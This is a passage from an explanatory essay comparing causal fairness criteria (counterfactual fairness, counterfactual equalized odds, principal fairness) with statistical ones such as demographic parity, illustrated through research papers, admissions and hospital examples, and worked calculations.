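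- **Positive switch rate.** The share of people with a negative prediction who would have had a positive one with a different attribute.
- **Negative switch rate.** The share of people with a positive prediction who would have had a negative one.

An experiment with artificial data gave the discovery algorithm different background assumptions about an attribute $A$ and two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The data and the classifier (a logistic regression that did not use $A$) stayed the same.

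| Assumption | Average positive switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0% to 60% |
| Neither feature affects A | 57.9% | 50% to 66.7% |
| A has no direct effect on X₁ | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |
| A has no direct effect on X₂ | 18.4% | 0% to 59.2% |

An auditor who assumed that neither feature affects $A$ would find severe unfairness, while one who ruled out a direct effect on $X_1$ would find almost none. Both would report fairly narrow intervals.

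Valério and colleagues also examined court records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. They trained three classifiers to predict who would reoffend within two years, without giving them race. They assumed that race, age and sex can affect the other recorded variables but are not affected by them or by one another. Under this assumption, across the three classifiers, between 27% and 42% of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have been predicted to reoffend if they had been Black. None of the intervals for the individual classifiers was more than 5 percentage points wide. In census records of income, they found clear evidence of bias against women only when they made a similar assumption.

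The intervals measure only disagreement among the learned graphs. Every model in the set has linear equations and no unmeasured common causes, so an error they all share would not widen the intervals.

### Unmeasured common causes

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measure how unfair a supposedly fair predictor would be if an unmeasured common cause existed. They return to the law-school data and assume that race affects both college grades (GPA) and the entrance exam (LSAT), and that GPA affects LSAT. The method has four steps:

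1. Fit a model without an unmeasured common cause, and train a fair predictor on the parts of GPA and LSAT that the model leaves unexplained.
2. Fit a second model in which these unexplained parts have a correlation of $p$.
3. Use the second model to compute what each student's GPA and LSAT would have been if their race had been different.
4. Give these scores to the predictor and average the squared changes in its predictions.

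The data cannot determine the correlation $p$, so the analyst repeats the calculation for a range of values. The analyst can also look for the smallest $p$ that would make the predictor unacceptably unfair and ask experts whether a correlation that large is plausible.

For the law-school data, unfairness rose quickly as $p$ moved away from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. The pattern was similar for a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service when Kilbertus and colleagues allowed three measures of job satisfaction to share unmeasured causes. In both cases, unfairness stayed below the figures for predictors trained with no fairness constraint. But the researchers calculated those figures differently, as the average squared gap between an unconstrained predictor and the fair one on the real data. Two predictors can differ because one is more accurate,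 so the comparison doesn't show which is less fair.

The unfairness they found may not come from the common cause at all. Write $A$ for race, $G$ for GPA and $L$ for LSAT, and suppose

$$G = \alpha A + \varepsilon_G, \qquad L = \beta A + \gamma G + \varepsilon_L.$$

If motivation influences both scores, $\varepsilon_L$ is higher by $k$ points on average for each extra point of $\varepsilon_G$. An analyst who ignores this will estimate the effect of GPA on LSAT as $\gamma + k$ instead of $\gamma$, and the direct effect of race on LSAT as $\beta - k\alpha$ instead of $\beta$. The unexplained part of LSAT is $\varepsilon_L - k\varepsilon_G$. Race affects neither term, so a predictor that uses this quantity is still fair. The analyst gets the total effect of race on LSAT right, but not how much of it is direct and how much passes through GPA.

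The same cancellation occurs with the curved equations that Kilbertus and colleagues use if those equations fit well, and the measured unfairness should then be zero for every $p$. The unfairness they found probably comes from imperfect fit, or from a penalty in the fitting procedure that keeps the coefficients small. They suspect that a slight misfit causes the initial rise.

A factor linked to race itself would be more serious. If family wealth differs by race and also raises grades, the analyst will misjudge the total effect of race, and the errors will not cancel. Neither experiment includes such a factor.

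### Data that earlier decisions have selected

Even if the attribute has no such link to other factors in the general population, the way people enter a data set can create one. Suppose that in both groups, half of people have an ability of 60, a quarter 70, an eighth 80, and so on. Coaching adds 10 points to everyone's score in group 1, and only people who score at least 70 apply to the university.

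In group 0, no one with an ability of 60 applies. Of those who do apply, half score 70, a quarter score 80, and so on. In group 1 everyone applies, and the scores have the same distribution. An analyst who sees only applicants therefore concludes that group membership has no effect. Ranking by the raw score then seems counterfactually fair, even though every applicant in group 0 would have scored 10 points more in group 1.

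In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) report that almost all the models they found in the literature on counterfactual fairness assume that the background factors are independent of one another and that nothing else in the model affects the protected attribute. These assumptions imply that the women in the data, had they been men, would on average look like the men in the data. A randomized trial guarantees something like this for its two arms, but nothing guarantees it for law-school applicants, because some men who applied might never have gone to college if they had been women.

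Fawkes and colleagues also imagine a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who still gets good enough grades to apply is probably exceptional, and without the disability would have done far better than most applicants. But the usual kind of model would treat their counterfactual self as an average applicant without the disability.

Census figures can sometimes reveal the problem. If the two groups in our example are equally large, people in group 0 are half as likely to apply as people in group 1. The usual model is right only if this ratio holds for every kind of person. But someone in group 0 who scores 70 is certain to apply, so in group 1 they would have to apply with a probability of 2, which is impossible.

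Fawkes and colleagues apply this test to Adult, the standard set of US census records for predicting income. Adult includes everyone in the census who met fixed conditions on working hours and earnings, and women are about half as likely as men to be in it. So no model of the usual kind can have the right counterfactuals for sex. The proof assumes that sex at birth is effectively random in the general population. They don't extend it to race, because a child's race is correlated with family circumstances from birth. The law-school data have no fixed rule for inclusion, so for those data they argue only that people's grades influence whether they apply.

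Valério and colleagues used the same census records and the usual kind of model, and reported strong evidence that classifiers were biased against women. The classifiers may well be biased, but the narrow uncertainty intervals don't account for this source of error.

A predictor that is fair according to a model of the usual kind satisfies demographic parity on the data used to fit the model. In our example, ranking by raw score would select the same share of applicants from each group. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that when the model's counterfactuals are wrong, demographic parity may be the only kind of fairness the method delivers.

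### Changing a name in a prompt

We could avoid these problems by using the narrow comparison from Ana's case, which changed only the sex on her form. Fawkes and colleagues point out that an applicant's grades come before the application, so the grades should stay the same in this comparison.

Auditors test language models for counterfactual fairness by changing a name or pronoun in a prompt and comparing the answers. We could not learn how a human recruiter would have judged the same résumé under another name, because they would remember the first version. A language model can process each version in a separate session with no memory of the other, so the auditor can observe both potential outcomes without a causal graph or equations.

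Suppose an auditor gives a model 1,000 résumés with men's names, and it recommends 500 for interview. When the same résumés have women's names, it recommends 470, a gap of 3 percentage points. That gap could be the net result of larger changes in both directions. For example, if 80 of the 500 recommended résumés are rejected under a woman's name and 50 of the 500 rejected ones are recommended, the negative switch rate is 16% and the positive switch rate is 10%.

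Some of these switches may be due to chance, since language models often choose their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently. The auditor should therefore run each version many times and compare how often the model recommends an interview. Counterfactual fairness also compares probabilities, so the auditor doesn't need to pair individual runs with one name to runs with the other. The test therefore avoids the problem that makes harm unidentifiable in a trial.

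The result covers only the direct effect of the words the auditor changed. The test would not flag Ana's rejection, because her exam score and choice of department would stay the same.

The edited text can also describe someone unusual. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) raises this objection to changing only the protected attribute in credit data. Because of residential segregation, changing an applicant's race but not their postal code may produce a combination that rarely occurs. An edited résumé might have a man's name above a degree from a women's college, and the model could be reacting to the mismatch rather than to gender.

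Popoola and Sheppard instead pair each applicant with a real one from the other group who has similar finances and the same recorded credit outcome, though they don't claim this person is a true counterfactual. The match is more realistic, but it holds income nearly fixed, so it would also miss any unfairness that works through income.

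## Do causal fairness criteria lead to better decisions than statistical ones?

Counterfactual fairness is hard to check, so an auditor might prefer to compare acceptance rates. Two imaginary universities show what that comparison could miss. Each has two departments and admits 40% of its male and 40% of its female applicants.

| | Department 1 | Department 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| University A, men | 40% | 40% | 40% |
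| University A, women | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| University B, men | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| University B, women | 50% | 20% | 40% |

At University B, one third of the men and two thirds of the women apply to department 1. Both departments admit women at lower rates than men, but the overall admission rates for men and women are equal because more women apply to department 1, which is easier to enter. A woman who applied to department 2 had a 20% chance of admission. Had she been a man, she would have had at least a 30% chance whichever department she applied to. University B therefore violates counterfactual fairness, although, like University A, it satisfies demographic parity.

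An auditor who compared men and women within each department would find the problem without using counterfactuals, but choosing to look within departments already depends on a view of how sex affects admission. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) points out that demographic parity is vulnerable to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the totals disappears or reverses within subgroups. It also proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in a model of the Berkeley case without hidden common causes. In that model, an auditor who found unequal overall rates could conclude that counterfactual fairness was violated, but equal rates would not rule out a violation.

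### The admissions simulation

A criterion that detects unfairness well can still lead to bad decisions when a designer imposes it as a constraint. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is the usual result. The paper considers criteria based on changing a person's protected attribute, such as counterfactual fairness, and criteria based on what would have happened under a different decision, such as whether a rejected applicant would have graduated if admitted.

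In their simulation, 100,000 people apply to a college with room for half of them. One third belong to a disadvantaged group. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores, and preparation affects who graduates. The college sees only race and test score. The value of admitting an applicant with record $x$ is

$$u(x) = P(\text{graduates if admitted} \mid x) + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{disadvantaged group}\},$$

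where $\lambda$ is the weight on diversity and can be zero or any positive number. For each criterion, Nilforoshan and colleagues computed the best policy that satisfies it, using $\lambda = 1/4$. In every case, some other policy of the same size produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

The loss was greatest for counterfactual fairness, which forced the college to admit everyone with the same probability. Suppose the highest chance of admission is 90%, for applicants in group 0 who score 80. Counterfactual fairness requires this to equal the average chance they would have had in group 1, where they might have had any score. Nobody in group 1 has a chance above 90%, so the average can be 90% only if everyone in group 1 has a 90% chance. Everyone in group 0 must then have a 90% chance too, because their chances must also equal the average they would have had in group 1. The college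 has room for only half of the applicants, so it has to lower everyone's chance to 50%.

By a rough calculation from the paper's equations, about 31,000 of the 50,000 students admitted by this lottery would graduate. If the college instead admitted the higher-scoring half of each group, the class would be equally diverse and about 38,500 would graduate. The college could then give a few more places to the disadvantaged group and still have far more graduates than under the lottery.

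The college can sometimes avoid the lottery. If changing an applicant's race would change their score by exactly 10 points, as in the earlier example of coaching, cutoffs set 10 points apart are counterfactually fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such exact effects to be rare. Kusner and colleagues avoided the lottery in their law-school experiment by holding each student's inferred knowledge fixed in the counterfactual, but the college in Nilforoshan and colleagues' example has to decide from the score itself, which changes with race. If that college also recorded a characteristic that race doesn't affect, such as age in their example, a fair policy could use it, but the college would then admit people by age alone.

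### Why the other criteria fail too

The general theorem covers stakeholders who agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants of the same race, but who may disagree about how much to favor one race over another. Any policy that some stakeholder could defend against every alternative then ranks applicants within each racial group and admits those above that group's cutoff.

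With two groups, the college must choose two cutoffs. Counterfactual equalized odds requires the groups to have equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. Filling the available places is a third requirement. Two cutoffs can satisfy all three only by coincidence, which a slight change in the population would undo. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that "almost every" population has a policy that all the stakeholders prefer to any policy satisfying the criterion, and the exceptions are these coincidences. They prove the same for principal fairness and for path-specific fairness, under some technical conditions.

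The argument does not favor statistical criteria in general. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove the same result for ordinary equalized odds, which also imposes two conditions on the groups. Demographic parity imposes only one, so one cutoff for each group can satisfy it. In the simulation, admitting the half of each group most likely to graduate satisfies demographic parity, and no other policy produces both more graduates and more diversity.

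Counterfactual predictive parity also imposes only one condition: among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted must be the same in each group. But it can hurt the disadvantaged group. If the college admits everyone whose chance of graduating is above the same cutoff, rejected applicants from the disadvantaged group tend to be less likely to graduate than other rejected applicants. To equalize the shares, the college has to reject some of the disadvantaged group's stronger applicants, which makes the class less diverse and reduces the number of graduates. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove this for a common family of distributions when the disadvantaged group has the lower average graduation rate.

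### How much depends on the assumed preferences?

The theorem assumes that all stakeholders rank applicants of the same race in the same order. It may therefore not apply if one stakeholder wants to favor applicants from poor families and another wants to admit those most likely to graduate. It also leaves out anyone who cares about how the college chooses its students, since the utility depends only on who gets in. For example, someone who objects to different cutoffs for different races might prefer the lottery even knowing that fewer people will graduate.

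The theorem also does not establish how large the loss is. A policy that satisfies equalized odds exactly may produce only slightly fewer graduates than the alternative, and one that satisfies it approximately may lose none. The lottery shows that the loss can be large, but only for criteria that change the attribute and under particular assumptions about the attribute's effects.

Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraints and maximize a utility function that includes the desired outcomes, among them diversity. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) supports this approach. It found that policies chosen for their predictive accuracy and fairness were often worse for the people involved than policies chosen directly for their effects on those people. When fairness meant doing as well as possible by the worst-off group, policies with different rules for each group kept about 98% of the decision-maker's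 maximum utility.

A utility can also be unfair. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) considers decision-makers who gain by using a protected attribute to infer something else about a person. It proposes correcting the utility rather than relying on constraints, because in some cases it describes, every policy that satisfies the counterfactual fairness constraint seems unfair, and in others equalized odds is inappropriate.

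Causal analysis can also help a designer decide which fairness constraints are worth the loss in predictive performance. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) blocks one causal path at a time and measures how much the disparity between groups falls for each unit of performance lost. On a range of real data sets, fairness and performance were almost always in tension. These measurements depend on the recorded outcomes being accurate, and *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) notes that bias in recorded outcomes is one reason for imposing demographic parity. If an employer's performance ratings undervalue women, a fair rule will seem inaccurate because it doesn't reproduce that error.

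### Is counterfactual fairness demographic parity under another name?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are nearly equivalent. If they were fully equivalent, nobody would need a causal model. Their proof that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity assumes that the hidden factors behind a prediction are independent of the protected attribute, so both groups have the same mix of hidden factors. A counterfactually fair prediction doesn't change with the attribute, so both groups also have the same distribution of predictions, as demographic parity requires.

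In the other direction, they claim that any predictor satisfying demographic parity can become counterfactually fair after a "trivial" modification. The modification defines the prediction as the person's hidden factor, so the new predictor reports this factor unchanged and the attribute has no effect on it. For the lender who decides by birthday and sex, this would mean defining approval as the applicant's hidden merit and declaring the lender counterfactually fair.

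Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, objects that a quantity defined in this way need not be a cause of anything. Silva, one of the authors of the original definition, gives a counterexample in which the university rates applicants by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average:

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}.$$

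If scores are normally distributed, the ratings have the same distribution in every group, so demographic parity holds. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores a person would have in group 0 and in group 1. For an applicant rated 2 in group 0, the rating she would have had in group 1 has mean $2\rho$ and variance $1 - \rho^2$. If $\rho = 1$, her rating would certainly have been 2, and the rule is counterfactually fair. The mean falls to 1 if $\rho = 0.5$ and to 0 if $\rho = 0$. Nobody observes both scores for the same person, so no data on scores can determine $\rho$.

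This rule is almost identical to one of Rosenblatt and Witter's benchmarks, which adjusts predictions to give each group the same mean and standard deviation. They report that two simple methods of this kind beat three versions of Kusner and colleagues' algorithms on fairness, accuracy and speed. But they measured fairness partly by testing whether predictions were independent of group, a test that a method designed for demographic parity should pass easily. Silva also points out that Rosenblatt and Witter's version of the level 1 algorithm uses every variable except the protected attribute. This is fairness through unawareness, the approach that counterfactual fairness was meant to replace.

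A counterfactually fair decision also may not satisfy demographic parity if the protected attribute is correlated with something it doesn't cause. For example, a lender that uses the race of an applicant's mother to decide on loans is counterfactually fair with respect to the applicant's race, but its approval rates could differ greatly between races.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that demographic parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a causal model. Their result applies to an analyst who is free to invent the model. It is a good argument against accepting a company's claim of counterfactual fairness when the company chose its own model, but it doesn't show that the two criteria are equivalent.

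Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) prove a narrower equivalence in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. They imagine students who differ in a hidden ability $V$ that is independent of gender. A predictor of their grades is counterfactually fair if and only if its predictions have the same distribution for every gender at each level of ability. This is demographic parity within each level of ability, which is stricter than demographic parity overall.

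The result needs two assumptions:

- The student's records and gender together determine $V$ exactly.
- The counterfactual keeps the student's ability but draws new values for everything else that is random, such as whether a noisy neighbor interrupted her homework.

Redrawing the noise removes the difficulty in Silva's example, because it no longer matters which score in one group corresponds to which score in the other. It also changes the question from what would have happened to this student with this neighbor to what typically happens to students of her ability.

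The equivalence leads to a simple correction. Suppose a woman's predicted grade is 70, which puts her at the 75th percentile among women of her ability, while men of the same ability at the 75th percentile have a predicted grade of 80. If there are as many men as women, the correction gives both the average, 75. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that the error from a limited sample shrinks as the sample grows. But they assume the formula for ability is known, and a company could make unfair predictions meet the criterion by choosing a convenient formula.

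### Which statistic fits which causal setting?

Different statistical criteria can match counterfactual fairness, depending on how the data arose. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) identifies three settings, each with its own matching criterion.

| What went wrong with the data | Matching criterion |
|---|---|
| Measurement error: the recorded outcomes are distorted | Demographic parity |
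| Selection on the label: entry into the data depends on the outcome | Equalized odds |
| Selection on predictors: entry into the data depends on the inputs | Calibration |

The simplest case is a predictor that uses only traits the protected attribute doesn't affect. If the outcomes are distorted but everyone is in the data, those traits have the same distribution in each group, and so do the predictions. Selection can make the traits differ between groups in the data even when they don't in the population.

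Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and half of each group repays a loan. A fair predictor approves 80% of those who repay and 20% of those who don't. The records include everyone in group 0 but are missing half of the people in group 1 who didn't repay.

| In the records | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved among those who repaid | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Approved among those who did not | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
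| Approved overall | 50% | 60% |
| Repaid among those approved | 80% | 89% |

The predictor satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity or calibration, so an auditor who tested for either of those two would reject it even though it is fair. If entry had depended on the traits instead, people with the same prediction would have repaid at the same rate in each group, and calibration would be the right test.

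This makes some audits much easier, since it is easier to know how people came to be included in the data than to know every equation in a causal model. Passing the matching test is still weaker evidence than failing it. Silva's standardized rating satisfies demographic parity for every value of $\rho$, so the equivalence must depend on assumptions that exclude such cases.

Anthis and Veitch also argue that fairness and accuracy need not conflict. Under conditions they consider plausible, the counterfactually fair predictor is the most accurate one for a population without the bias, so its lower accuracy on biased data is not a real drawback. Developers can seldom confirm this because they usually lack unbiased data.

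### Imagining a different decision

Ordinary equalized odds can be misleading when past decisions changed the recorded outcomes. Suppose a hospital offers follow-up care to keep patients from having to return. In each of two groups of 100 patients, 40 would return without the care, and the care always works. In the past, doctors gave it to 30 of these 40 patients in group 0 but to only 10 in group 1.

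| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would return without care | 40 | 40 |
| Received care and stayed well | 30 | 10 |
| Recorded as returning | 10 | 30 |

The groups have the same need for care, but group 1 appears in the records to have three times the risk. A system trained to predict recorded returns would learn this difference and might direct care away from group 0, where care had been keeping 30 people well.

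Suppose a better system flags exactly the 40 patients in each group who need care. Among patients recorded as staying well, it flags 30 of 90 in group 0 (33%) and 10 of 70 in group 1 (14%). It therefore fails equalized odds even though it makes no mistakes, because the apparent false alarms are patients who stayed well because of the care they had received.

Counterfactual equalized odds replaces the recorded outcome with the potential outcome without care. Among patients who would return without care, the system must flag the same share in each group, and the same must hold among those who would not. The perfect system passes because, in both groups, it flags everyone who would return without care and no one who would not. Nilforoshan and colleagues credit this criterion to Coston and colleagues (2020) and Mishler and colleagues (2021). In Nilforoshan's college example, the potential outcome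 is whether an applicant would graduate if admitted.

This criterion needs only one potential outcome for each person, so it avoids the pairing problem that made harm unidentifiable. The hospital can estimate a patient's risk without care by looking at similar patients who didn't receive it. As with any estimate from ordinary records, this will be wrong if doctors chose whom to treat based partly on something they didn't record, such as signs of frailty.

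Principal fairness, which Imai and Jiang proposed in 2020, uses both potential outcomes. In the college example, it separates applicants who would graduate only if admitted from those who would graduate anyway, perhaps at another college. Suppose 40 applicants in each group would graduate if admitted, and the college admits 20 of them.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate only if admitted | 10 of 10 admitted | 15 of 30 admitted |
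| Graduate either way | 10 of 30 admitted | 5 of 10 admitted |
| Total | 20 of 40 admitted | 20 of 40 admitted |

The totals satisfy this part of counterfactual equalized odds, but the college admits everyone in group 0 who needs the place and only half of those who need it in group 1. This difference violates principal fairness, and it matters a great deal if the purpose of admission is to help people graduate. However, nobody can observe which applicants would graduate either way, so the college faces the pairing problem again and may only be able to put bounds on the difference unless it assumes monotonicity.

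### Fair actions and fair outcomes

Equal decisions can still lead to unequal results. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a job-training program that admits two groups equally, although members of one group are less able to finish because of transport or childcare. They call a policy's actions fair if people with the same recorded characteristics have the same chance of training in either group, and its outcomes fair if these people can also expect the same result. They also give counterfactual versions of both definitions, in which a person's other characteristics change when their group does.

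Both kinds of fairness are possible together only if neither group does better under every available action. Suppose these are the chances of finding a job for people who have the same characteristics apart from their group:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without training | 50% | 40% |
| With training | 60% | 65% |

Group 0 does better without training and group 1 does better with it, so the condition holds. If the program trains a share $p$ of each group, the outcomes are equal when

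$$50 + 10p = 40 + 25p,$$

which gives $p = 2/3$. The program trains two thirds of each group, and 57% of each group find jobs.

But if the program trained everybody, 60% of group 0 and 65% of group 1 would find jobs. Both groups would be better off, though less equal. Bian and colleagues' method first looks for the policies that are fairest on the two measures, then chooses the most valuable of these. They say it will automatically select a doubly fair policy if one exists, so here it would leave a third of the people untrained.

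If training raised group 1's chance only to 55%, group 0 would do better in both rows and no doubly fair policy would exist. The program could still have fair outcomes by training everyone in group 1 and half of group 0, so that 55% of each group found jobs. When there are enough places for everyone, this policy denies training to half of group 0 without benefiting group 1. When the groups are the same size and there are places for only three quarters of the people, the policy also gets the most people into work, because training raises group 1's chance of finding a job by more.

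Bian and colleagues report that, in motor insurance and entrepreneurship training data, their method made decisions fairer on both measures with a modest loss of revenue. Their analysis of the training program found that one group was nearly 20% less likely to secure an internship, a gap they would have missed by checking only who got into the program.

### Comparing the criteria

| | Statistical criteria | Criteria that change the attribute | Criteria that change the decision |
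|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Groups and decisions, and usually outcomes | A model of how the attribute affects each person's records | Outcomes under a decision that some people did not receive |
| Ease of audit | Anyone with the records can count | Disputed models can give opposite verdicts | A trial or good records may be enough, except for principal fairness |
| Protection for an individual | None beyond the group average | Direct, if the model is right | Only an equal rate among people with the same potential outcomes |
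| Possible effect on the disadvantaged group | Demographic parity can bring in more of its members | A lottery can replace selection by merit or need | Predictive parity can exclude its stronger members |

Neither statistical nor causal fairness criteria guarantee good decisions. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance of hospital care satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds, counterfactual fairness, counterfactual equalized odds and principal fairness, even when it gives care to people who don't need it and denies it to people who do.

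For a decision that allocates help, such as the hospital's, counterfactual equalized odds seems a better check than its statistical version. It corrects a definite error in the records, and medical researchers already make the same assumptions when they estimate treatment effects. The case for counterfactual fairness is weaker when an attribute affects people's records in complicated ways, because the right correction depends on pairings that nobody can observe. Demographic parity is easier to audit, but University B would satisfy it.

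Maximizing a stated utility, as Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend, doesn't avoid causal questions either. The college needs to know who would graduate if admitted, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give diversity. Also, if the utility counted only the number of graduates and the number of women admitted, University B would have no reason to stop holding women to a harder standard in both departments unless the practice reduced one of those numbers.
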